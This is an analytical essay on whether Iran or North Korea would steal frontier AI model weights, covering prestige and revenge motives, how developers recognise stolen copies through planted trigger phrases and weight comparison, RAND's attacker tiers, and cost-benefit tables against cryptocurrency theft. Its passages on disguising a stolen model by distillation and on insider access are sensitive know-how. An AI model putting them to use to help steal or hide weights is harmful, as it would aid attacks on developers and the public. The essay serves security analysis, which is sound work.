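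In December 2025, Iran and Russia signed an agreement on AI and cybersecurity, according to Iran International's *Tehran and Moscow sign deal on AI, cybersecurity* (2025). They held more talks on cybersecurity in Moscow in August 2026, according to Press TV's *Iran, Russia discuss cybersecurity cooperation, protection of critical infrastructure* (2026). Their broader partnership treaty, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Treaty on the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2025), commits their intelligence agencies to exchange information. It also promises payment systems that do not depend on other countries, which would make it easier for Russia to pay Iran for stolen weights.

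None of these reports mentions stolen weights. Most of the known military and surveillance AI has also gone to Iran and North Korea rather than come from them, and Recorded Future links Iran's progress to Russian and Chinese technology. A stolen frontier model would be one of the few AI products that Iran or North Korea could offer Russia in return. No similar AI agreement between Iran and North Korea appears to be public, so a deal between them would more likely go through their old missile trade.

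## Prestige, retaliation and public release

A state might also steal a model for status or revenge, neither of which requires the model to earn money or do useful work. The state could demonstrate the model on a single server, and it would need no AI chips to publish the weights.

### Who would be impressed

A government could present a stolen model as its own scientists' work. This would impress its citizens, and perhaps neighboring countries and trading partners, but only if the theft stayed hidden.

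Either government could show off a stolen model as a trophy taken from the United States. That would appeal to loyal supporters at home and to America's other opponents, and part of the purpose would be to embarrass the United States. This would work only if people knew about the theft.

The hackers could also present the model only to the country's leaders. Their agency might then get a larger budget or an advantage over a rival, such as Iran's Ministry of Intelligence over the Revolutionary Guard. Individual hackers may benefit too, since defectors have described North Korea's hackers as a privileged group with good housing. Seeking status this way is most compatible with using the model for spying or theft. It could also lead to a theft that does little for the country, since the agency would get the credit even if hardly anyone used the model. No public evidence shows that either leadership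 has rewarded anyone for stealing AI, so this motive is an inference from how such agencies work.

### AI in each state's image

Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran "must become part of the top ten countries in the world in AI", as Atwood reports. In 2022 a state-affiliated research institute proposed reaching the top ten within ten years, with $8 billion of government money. In May 2025 bne IntelliNews reported that the government still aimed to reach the top ten by 2032 and wanted to close the gap with Saudi Arabia and Israel. But the government set aside only $115.6 million that year, about a seventh of the $800 million a year that the 2022 proposal implied. Officials who have a public target but too little money to meet it might be tempted to steal model weights.

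Stealing a model would not be a very good way for Iran to climb the AI rankings. The index that ranks it thirteenth measures research, and a secret model would add nothing to that. Some other rankings, such as Stanford University's, also count notable models, but Iran would have to disclose a model to get credit for it.

Iran also uses computing to show that it can resist the United States. It named its national data center after Qasem Soleimani, the Revolutionary Guard commander whom the United States killed in a drone strike in 2020. According to Atwood, an official at the opening celebrated that Iran had finished the center despite American sanctions.

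North Korea has promoted its AI research for decades. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* dates Eunbyul, an early program that played the board game Go, to 1998. Later versions won computer Go tournaments in Japan. In February 2025 the state outlet Voice of Korea introduced the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University as a group of experts. The institute's study materials included a document about writing essays with GPT-4, according to Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US," Says North Korea*. That June the university's website announced a "high goal" of using GPT technology to replace intellectual labor, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. Kim Jong Un again called for AI in weapons during a tour of weapons factories in September 2026, according to Reddy (2026), in *Kim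 Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*.

North Korea has little known AI research. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* counts 161 North Korean AI publications from 2017 to 2023, compared with about 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States. The count excludes North Korea's domestic journals, so it probably understates the country's research. Even so, such a small output gives the government a reason to want something more impressive to show.

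### Captured and copied drones

Iran's best-known trophy is an RQ-170, an American stealth drone that came down in eastern Iran in December 2011. Iran said its specialists had taken control of the drone, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Within days, Iranian television showed the drone almost undamaged. President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused. In 2014 Iran unveiled what it called a working copy, and it later built a family of drones with the same flying-wing shape.

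Iran used the drone first as a trophy and then as the basis for a national achievement. By November 2025, Iranian state television was calling the Shahed-161, one of the smaller drones in this family, a "leap in indigenous defense tech" (quoted by Recorded Future).

But Iran had little to lose by displaying the RQ-170. The United States already knew that it had lost the drone and roughly where, whereas a developer might not know that its weights had been stolen until the state showed off the model. Iran could also say that the drone had violated its airspace, but a state that stole weights would be the intruder.

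North Korea has displayed drones that look American, though it is not known to have captured an American drone. In July 2023 it showed the visiting Russian defense minister the Saetbyol-4 and Saetbyol-9, which closely resemble the American Global Hawk and Reaper, and then displayed them at a military parade. The designers could have copied the shapes from photographs. The sensors, engines and communications matter more, and outsiders could not inspect them. Outsiders also could not examine the upgraded reconnaissance drones that Kim inspected in March 2025. State media said these could detect targets on land and at sea, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*.

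To gain prestige from a language model, a state would have to show what the model can do, because there is nothing to look at, as there is when a drone flies past a crowd. Skeptical foreigners would want to ask the model questions.

### How a display could expose the theft

A frontier model from a country with few AI chips would look suspicious before anyone tested it. If the public could use it, the original developer could compare its answers to unusual questions with those of its own model. Banerjee suggests that developers train their models in advance to react in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a suspected copy reacts the same way, that is strong evidence of theft. If the thief publishes the weights, the developer can compare them directly with its own, since ordinary retraining usually changes weights only slightly.

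Small peculiarities can be enough to identify a model. In 2024 a team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Developers in China noticed that it could read characters from ancient bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as their own model, MiniCPM, which they had trained on unpublished scans of the strips. The students apologized and withdrew Llama3-V. MiniCPM was free to download, so the students had not stolen its weights, but the case shows how hard it is to disguise a copied model without knowing which peculiarities its developers will look for.

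Distilling the stolen model into a new one would be a better disguise, because the new model's weights would not match the stolen ones. But the new model would probably be weaker, and its answers might still resemble the original's.

If the theft became public, the developer and likely targets would be on guard, as they would be after a ransom demand. A foreign buyer might no longer want a copy, and the United States could retaliate. North Korea already faces severe sanctions and has nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it may not fear retaliation much. Iran has more to fear, since American aircraft have bombed it and the ceasefire has not held.

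A state could avoid most of this risk by showing the model only in a scripted television demonstration. But viewers could not tell whether a stolen model, a free one or a human was writing the answers. If the demonstration reveals too little for the developer to recognize its model, a free model could probably produce much the same answers.

### A cheaper national model

Iran or North Korea could present a strong AI model as its own without stealing one. Its engineers could download an open-weight model, train it further on Persian or Korean text, and give it a national name. Other governments do this openly. In 2025, Singapore's national AI program built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

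An open-weight model would be a few months behind the frontier, but most citizens would not notice. Experts might recognize it, as the Chinese developers recognized their own model in Llama3-V. That would be embarrassing, but it would not reveal a spying operation or give the United States a reason to retaliate. Iran has already survived a similar embarrassment over reports that its Simorgh supercomputer contained American chips.

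A government can also invent an achievement. On 1 March 2026 Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and an AI-generated video of the ship burning circulated at the same time, according to Recorded Future. A government willing to exaggerate on that scale could also claim to have a frontier model, so prestige at home is a weak reason to steal weights. A theft could still serve as a trophy, because it would show that the country's hackers beat an American company, which a free model cannot do. But judging by Asia Business Daily's headline, North Korea could treat DeepSeek's success as an American defeat despite having no part in it.

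### Sony and the Iranian leaks

In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures. They published executives' emails, employees' personal details and several unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un, and the hackers threatened cinemas that planned to show it. Sony canceled the wide release, then sold the film online and showed it in a few hundred cinemas. The film made about $40 million online, while Sony expected to spend about $35 million that financial year on investigation and repairs.

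The United States blamed North Korea and imposed new sanctions on three organizations and ten people. North Korea denied responsibility but called the attack a "righteous deed" by its supporters. A state that published stolen weights under an invented name could likewise enjoy the victim's embarrassment without admitting the theft.

The Sony hack is good evidence that North Korea will accept some risk to punish an American company for an insult. It is weaker evidence that North Korea would retaliate against an AI developer, since none is known to have offended Kim comparably. North Korea's hackers have also become much better at stealing money since 2014, so revenge on a company now takes time they could spend on a profitable theft.

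Iran has published stolen material more often. Recorded Future lists hack-and-leak operations among the standard methods Iran's hackers used before they had AI. For example, after the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* published cartoons mocking Khamenei in January 2023, hackers offered data on more than 200,000 of its customers for sale and released a sample. Microsoft attributed the attack to an Iranian state group.

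In 2024 Iranian hackers stole documents from Donald Trump's presidential campaign and offered them to several news organizations, which declined to publish them. An independent journalist later published one file, with no obvious effect on the election. Leaked documents do little harm if nobody reads them. Published weights would depend less on news coverage, because people who wanted the model could download it from file-sharing networks, as they did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

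### Iran and the Gulf data centers

Iran's grievance against American technology companies became much stronger during the 2026 war. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers in early March, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. News organizations reported that the US military had used Claude, which runs on Amazon's servers, for intelligence and target identification during its strikes on Iran. The Iranian news agency Fars said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of such military uses.

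It is uncertain whether Iran chose the targets for that reason. According to heise online's *Iran*, nobody could verify the claim, and it might be a later justification for accidental hits. Amazon said that drones directly struck the two sites in the Emirates but that a drone landing nearby damaged the one in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The damage in Bahrain could have come from either a deliberate attack that narrowly missed or an accident.

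Later threats made Iran's intentions clearer. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard named 18 American companies as "legitimate targets" (The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026)). According to Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East*, the Guard said that American technology and AI companies were the main element in designing and tracking targets for assassination. The list included Google and Meta, which train large models, but also Boeing and Tesla, so AI was not Iran's only grievance. The following week the Guard named OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi as a target if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026)).

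In July the Guard claimed that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In September Amazon said it could not restore some customers' data, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) traces this damage to the March attacks, so it is unclear how much the July missiles added. *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (Press TV, 2026) presented the loss as the result of Iran's retaliation, which suggests that Iran's state media see damage to an American technology company as something to celebrate.

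The threats have continued. On 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that if the United States struck Iran again, Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centers in the region (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

These attacks and threats make revenge on an AI developer more plausible for Iran than for North Korea, but they also show that Iran can retaliate without stealing weights. A missile can reach Bahrain in minutes, while stealing weights may take months and fail. The threats also partly deter attacks, because Iran can announce in advance how it will respond. It could not threaten to publish stolen weights without revealing that it had them.

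### Who would gain from a release

Publishing the weights would cost the developer some sales. In the earlier ransom example, releasing the weights a month after the model's launch reduced the developer's profit by $300 million, slightly less than the $335 million of direct damage that Iran reported in its information technology sector. This suggests a release could badly hurt one company while barely affecting the American economy. However, criminals could do further damage by using the model to attack American hospitals, banks and utilities.

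If the thief released the weights publicly, it could not choose who else used the model. The United States, Israel and South Korea would gain fairly little, since their companies and agencies can already get frontier models from the developers. Groups without such access would gain more, including some that threaten the thief. The Islamic State killed more than 90 people in a bombing in the Iranian city of Kerman in 2024, and Iran would not want it to have a frontier model without safeguards. North Korea would be helping rival criminals find the flaws in cryptocurrency services that its own hackers look for. Hackers might also use the model against companies in China, a country both states depend on.

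A thief that published the weights would also give up its own advantage, because companies would hurry to find and fix the flaws that the model could exploit. If the thief waited until it had finished using the model, free models would have almost caught up and publication would do little harm. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because it would hurt the state diplomatically if the world knew about the theft. Publishing under a false name would reduce that harm, but American investigators have often traced such names back to Iran and North Korea.

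A thief who wants only revenge might do better to steal a developer's other files than its weights. Customers' private conversations or executives' emails could embarrass a company for years, as Sony's emails did, and they do not become outdated when a better free model appears. They would also be of little use to the thief's enemies.

Publishing stolen weights makes the most sense for a government that cannot use the model and has little left to lose. Iran could be in that position if new airstrikes destroyed its servers after it had stolen the weights. North Korea has money, active hackers and probably a way to get chips, so it would normally do better to keep the model private.

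## Whether the theft would repay its cost

A state would have to give something up to get a stolen model. A planner in Pyongyang or Tehran could weigh the choice like this:

net gain = (chance of success × added value) − cost of the operation − expected cost of retaliation − what the team would otherwise earn

The state receives the added value only if the theft succeeds. If it fails, the state has still paid for the operation and lost the team's time, and the United States may still retaliate. The last term in the formula means earnings after the team's own expenses, so salaries are not counted twice.

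No planner would have good figures for all of these inputs, so the formula is mainly useful for finding how likely success must be before a theft makes sense.

### What an attack costs

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks on AI developers into five operational capacity levels. Each level describes roughly the most resources an operation of that kind can use.

| Level | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
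|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies; also disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
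| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Besides having more money than an OC3 operation, an OC4 operation starts with a large hacking infrastructure and can use a state's legal cover and communications intercepts. An employee who steals the weights counts as OC3, despite having far less money and expertise than a gang, because defending against the two takes similar effort.

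RAND does not place North Korea or Iran on the scale. North Korea's better groups can probably mount OC4 operations. ODNI (2026), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, calls the country's cyber program "sophisticated and agile" in its annual threat assessment. It describes Iran's hackers as effective against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania, and notes that Iran struggled against Israeli cyberattacks during the two countries' 12-day war in 2025. Iran's usual operations therefore seem closer to OC3, though it could put more people and money into an operation it considered a priority.

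Either state could afford the $10 million for an OC4 operation. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million a year. An OC4 operation would take 1 to 3 percent of that. An OC5 operation would take more than the entire annual cyber budget, and even a state with the money could not quickly buy the necessary skills, which are years ahead of everyone else's.

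The budget figure is weak because RAND took it from a single defector's 2015 interview with the BBC. North Korea also pays its hackers much less than American professionals earn, so the same budget would pay for more people than it would in the United States.

### The cost of one more attack

A state that already has hackers, servers and hacking tools can carry out one more attack for much less than it would cost to start from scratch. RAND makes this point in criticizing the common practice of judging security by what it would cost to develop or buy the tools for a break-in. Its example is a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to find or buy. A criminal who needs the flaw for one job has to recover the whole $500,000 from that job. An intelligence agency may already have it for other purposes, in which case using it again costs almost nothing.

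The full cost still matters when a state decides whether to build a hacking force. North Korea made that decision long ago, and cryptocurrency theft more than pays for the force. Its hackers stole roughly $2 billion in 2025, between two and a half and five times the force's alleged annual budget, which also covers spying.

But if North Korea reuses a tool, defenders may discover the flaw it exploits. Frontier developers employ good security teams, and a team that finds an unknown flaw will report it so that the software's maker can fix it. North Korea could then no longer use the flaw against any other target. It would therefore have to weigh both the extra expense of one more attack and the chance of losing tools it wants to use elsewhere. That chance could be fairly high against a well-defended company.

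### The chance of success

Nobody has published a credible estimate of the chance that North Korea or Iran could steal a frontier model. RAND's experts rated individual steps, such as getting an employee's password, rather than whole operations. They also assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic security.

A theft usually takes several steps, so it can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, a three-step operation has a 34 percent chance and a five-step operation has a 17 percent chance. A persistent attacker can improve these odds by trying again or finding another way in. A frontier developer can lower them with better security than RAND assumed. RAND also expects the size of the files to help the developer, because terabytes of weights should be easier to monitor than smaller secrets.

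The size of the weights does not rule out a theft. ODNI reported that in March 2026 a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have taken 50 terabytes from an American medical technology company. That would be about 32 times the size of Kimi K3's weights. But the group may have exaggerated, and the victim was not an AI developer protecting its most valuable file.

North Korea's best chance of stealing weights may be through its IT workers. ODNI warns that the country's growing use of insiders threatens even companies with stronger defenses. An AI company's employees do not automatically have access to its weights, but they have already passed some of the obstacles an outsider would face.

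### When cryptocurrency theft is the better choice

In the earlier example, a stolen model helped North Korea's hackers take 10 percent more cryptocurrency for 6.5 months, which brought them an extra $108 million. The calculation below uses that $108 million as the added value and $10 million, the top of OC4, as the cost of the operation.

The team's other earnings are harder to estimate. According to Recorded Future, the $2.8 billion that the sanctions monitors counted from January 2024 to September 2025 came from more than 40 thefts. The Bybit theft accounted for about $1.5 billion, so the others averaged roughly $30 million. A team of 100 might manage one or several such thefts in the year that an OC4 operation takes. Theft can be quick. The Record reports that North Korean hackers broke into a supplier of the Japanese exchange DMM in late March 2024 and took $308 million from DMM in late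 May.

The table shows the expected net gain from trying to steal weights. It leaves out retaliation and the few million dollars for servers.

| Chance of success | Expected added value | After the cost of the operation | If the team gives up one $30 million theft | If the team gives up three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $11 million | $1 million | −$29 million | −$89 million |
| 25 percent | $27 million | $17 million | −$13 million | −$73 million |
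| 50 percent | $54 million | $44 million | $14 million | −$46 million |
| 75 percent | $81 million | $71 million | $41 million | −$19 million |

If the team gives up no other work, stealing weights breaks even at a success rate of just over 9 percent. The break-even rate rises to 37 percent if the team gives up one ordinary theft, and to 93 percent if it gives up three. No sensible planner would expect a 93 percent success rate against a frontier developer.

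A team with a good lead on a large exchange would do better to pursue it than to try to steal weights. North Korea kept about $3.5 billion of the Binance money after the freezes, so even a 2 percent chance of repeating that theft would be worth about $70 million. An attempt to steal weights with a 50 percent chance of success would be worth $44 million, before counting the team's other work.

Some of these assumptions favor cryptocurrency theft too much. The $30 million average counts only successful thefts, and Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026. The hackers also still have a backlog of Binance money to launder, so another large theft would bring in less for now. The backlog also reduces the value of a stolen model if the hackers use the model only to steal more coins.

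The comparison also assumes that the team would otherwise steal money. A unit like Kimsuky mostly spies, so North Korea would lose intelligence rather than money by diverting it. If those hackers had no urgent target, the 9 percent rate would be more accurate than the 37 percent one.

Intelligence could also justify the theft at lower odds of success. With a 25 percent chance of success and one ordinary theft given up, North Korea would lose $13 million on average. It would break even if a successful theft also brought intelligence worth $52 million, about 1 percent of the $4 billion military budget that the defector's figures imply. A government trying to fix a missile or read an enemy's plans could easily value the intelligence that highly, although a free model might provide most of it.

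### Retaliation and lost access

Each $10 million in expected losses from retaliation raises the break-even rate in the example by about nine percentage points. North Korea's expected losses are probably small, because it is already under severe sanctions and has nuclear weapons. The United States has indicted North Korean hackers many times, and they have gone on to steal more.

Iran has more to lose, especially when it is negotiating over sanctions. If the theft carried a 5 percent chance of costing Iran $1 billion in oil sales, the expected loss would be $50 million. Adding the $10 million operation brings the total to $60 million. To justify that at a 25 percent chance of success, the model would have to be worth $240 million to Iran, about twice what the government set aside for AI in 2025. This estimate leaves out the value of other work Iran's hackers could do instead. The risk of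 retaliation matters less during open war, because an enemy that is already bombing the country has fewer ways to punish it further.

Discovery would also make the next theft harder. Banerjee suggests that developers might tighten their security so much after one theft that attackers would get only "one chance", but adds that attackers might well get many, because security is hard. A state with only one chance should wait for a model worth taking. North Korea might then pass up an ordinary new release and save its best tools for a model that nobody outside the developer can use. Waiting is also risky, because security may improve in the meantime.

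### Signs of interest in AI and chips

A calculation cannot show that either government has considered the theft. The public record contains several signs of interest in related technology.

38 North describes a sharp division of roles among North Korea's IT workers. Most work only to earn money, but a smaller number have special responsibilities, such as acquiring intellectual property or targeting particular technologies, and may get assignments at short notice when an opportunity appears. This is the most relevant sign that North Korea might steal weights, because some of the workers also seek out AI companies. But 38 North does not mention weights, and an AI company has many other things worth stealing, including code, research notes and customers' data.

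South Korea's National Intelligence Service reported in March 2024 that North Korean hackers had broken into two South Korean makers of chip equipment, in December 2023 and February 2024, and taken product designs and photographs of the factories. The service suspected that North Korea was preparing to make its own chips because it needed them for satellites and missiles and sanctions made them hard to buy. Those chips can be much simpler than the ones that run frontier models. The intrusions show that North Korea will steal to get around a shortage of technology, but they have little bearing on whether it wants a model.

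The Iran case is more ambiguous. In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The files allegedly concerned processor security and cryptography, and some allegedly went to Iran. Google's security systems detected one engineer's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She and her husband then allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of computer screens. The night before they flew to Iran, about 24 photographs were allegedly taken of his employer's secrets.

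Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the three defendants are Iranian nationals and that the Google secrets concerned Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones. Tensor is a different chip from the Tensor Processing Unit, on which Google trains its large models. Prosecutors charged the three under the ordinary trade-secrets law, not the one for theft that benefits a foreign government, and did not say in their announcement that Tehran asked for the files. The allegations are unproven, and even if true, they show only that engineers took phone-chip secrets, perhaps for their own careers.

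None of these cases shows North Korea or Iran pursuing model weights. States that want weights could be expected to act this way, but so could states that want any foreign technology they can get. Much better evidence would be a developer catching an intruder looking for its weights, or an agency's order to obtain them.

### Why analysts disagree

Recorded Future makes the clearest case that North Korea wants frontier models. It says North Korea has the strongest motive of any state to get into restricted AI programs, because it can measure the benefit in stolen money. Most discussion of AI security focuses on China, and Recorded Future thinks this has led policymakers to overlook North Korea, which has a more immediate use for the technology.

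But the argument is about using a frontier model, and copying its weights is only one way to do that. Recorded Future's main example is a group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through someone who worked for a contractor, on the day Anthropic announced the model. Recorded Future also discusses fraudulent hiring and attacks on suppliers. Access like that group's would be cheaper for North Korea than stealing weights.

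Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that the weights themselves are valuable because a thief skips the training costs and escapes the safeguards. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether newer models would soon make the stolen one less valuable. Nevo replies that this matters for economic competition but not much for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

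Nevo is right about the danger of stolen weights, but a dangerous model is not necessarily worth the cost of stealing. North Korea would never have paid to train a frontier model, so stealing one doesn't save it that money. Once a free model can do the same harm, the stolen copy is just as dangerous as before but gives the thief no advantage. For hacking in late 2026, four to seven months is a better estimate of the lead an attacker would gain from a theft than the years Nevo says are possible.

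Banerjee is the main skeptic. Banerjee's objections and Ord's argument about the cost of inference apply most strongly to a state that wants to build an AI business or use the model widely. They apply less to North Korea's hackers, who can turn a few months' advantage into money. Banerjee does not estimate how much that might earn.

These analysts disagree mainly about whether the best closed models can do some important task that free ones can't, and how long any such gap would last. A test could partly settle this by measuring how much more a skilled team achieves on the same hard hacking jobs with a closed model than with a free one. Until someone publishes such a test, the 10 percent in the example is a guess.

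### What governments and developers say

ODNI's 2026 assessment lists three main aims of North Korea's hackers: evading financial sanctions, stealing money for the military, and spying to fill gaps in its weapons programs. It estimates North Korea's income from cryptocurrency and other financial crime at $1 billion or more a year. Stolen weights could serve all three aims. But the assessment's sections on AI and cyber threats do not mention anyone stealing weights, and the AI section names only China as a serious competitor.

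This omission is weak evidence that American intelligence sees no such threat. The assessment is a short public summary, and agencies may keep a specific warning secret. Many national security experts also told RAND researchers that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Still, the omission suggests that in March 2026 officials did not consider weight theft by North Korea or Iran important enough to warn the public about.

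In testimony on the assessment, the intelligence director named China and Russia as the most persistent cyber adversaries and Iran and North Korea as continuing threats, according to ExecutiveGov. She also expected advances in AI to speed up cyber operations.

Developers' security policies classify attackers by ability rather than nationality. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest models, designed to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most other attackers, including states that attack many companies at once with common methods. Anthropic did not promise that the standard would stop a state that singled out the company and used new methods or an insider. North Korea would be such a state if it used one of its IT workers as an insider to steal weights.

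Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's five security levels, each of which should stop attackers with a corresponding level of capability. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, the framework recommends at least the second level, which should stop a lone professional with a $10,000 budget. It recommends the fourth level only for models that could automate AI research. These are minimums, and Google's actual security may be much better, but the models most useful to North Korea's hackers do not necessarily get the strongest protection.

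When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it repeated RAND's judgment that companies could not yet stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states and would probably need help from national security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about protecting AI research secrets. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal secrets in conversations or at conferences.

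The policies show that developers take theft by states seriously and do not claim to be safe from it. The policies are not evidence that North Korea or Iran is trying to steal weights, because a company would prepare for capable attackers whether or not it had detected one.

### What would change the choice

The example's break-even rate is 37 percent if the team gives up one ordinary theft. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

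| Change | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| No change | 37 percent |
| The operation costs $1 million instead of $10 million | 29 percent |
| The thief takes the model two months before its release | 28 percent |
| The lead in hacking doubles to 13 months | 18 percent |
| The useful lead falls to 4.5 months | 53 percent |
| The model adds 5 percent to thefts instead of 10 | 74 percent |
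| The model adds 2 percent | Never worthwhile |

AI could reduce the cost of stealing weights by doing more of the hackers' work, though the money saved would matter less than the time. If the operation cost $1 million and AI let the team finish in a third of the time, North Korea would give up only $10 million of other earnings, and the break-even rate would fall to 10 percent. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that AI will favor attackers so heavily that even weak groups could steal from the leading developers. AI would also make cryptocurrency theft cheaper and help developers find their own security flaws, so it might not make weights a better target than exchanges.

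A stolen model would stay useful for longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models or American developers pulled further ahead. Either change could happen quickly and without any decision by North Korea or Iran.

If a developer does not offer a model to ordinary customers, a state cannot get access to it by opening a false account. Developers are most likely to restrict models with unusual hacking abilities, so restrictions that protect the public from misuse can also give a state a stronger reason to steal the weights.

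With hundreds of servers, North Korea could use a stolen model against thousands of targets at once, and Iran could offer it to more of its agencies. But more chips would also let them run more copies of a free model, so they would strengthen the case for theft only for work that the free model does badly. Iran would probably gain more from extra chips than North Korea, because it has less money to replace the servers it lost in the war.

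These calculations all assume that a state plans the theft from the start. A North Korean IT worker who already had a job at an AI company and came across the weights would not need a team of 100. The main cost might be the income lost if the worker lost the job. Managers demanded $10,000 a month from some workers, so a year without that income would cost North Korea about $120,000. A success rate of just over 0.1 percent would cover that loss, given a possible gain of $108 million.

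Hackers who break into a supplier for some other reason could also find weights by chance, as the criminals who breached Fireworks AI apparently did when they took unfinished weights. The risk of retaliation could make a planner hesitate, but a worker or hacker might copy the file before asking anyone. This would fit North Korea's habit of taking the easiest route and its practice of giving some IT workers assignments at short notice. North Korea could therefore end up with a frontier model without ever deciding that a dedicated operation was worthwhile.
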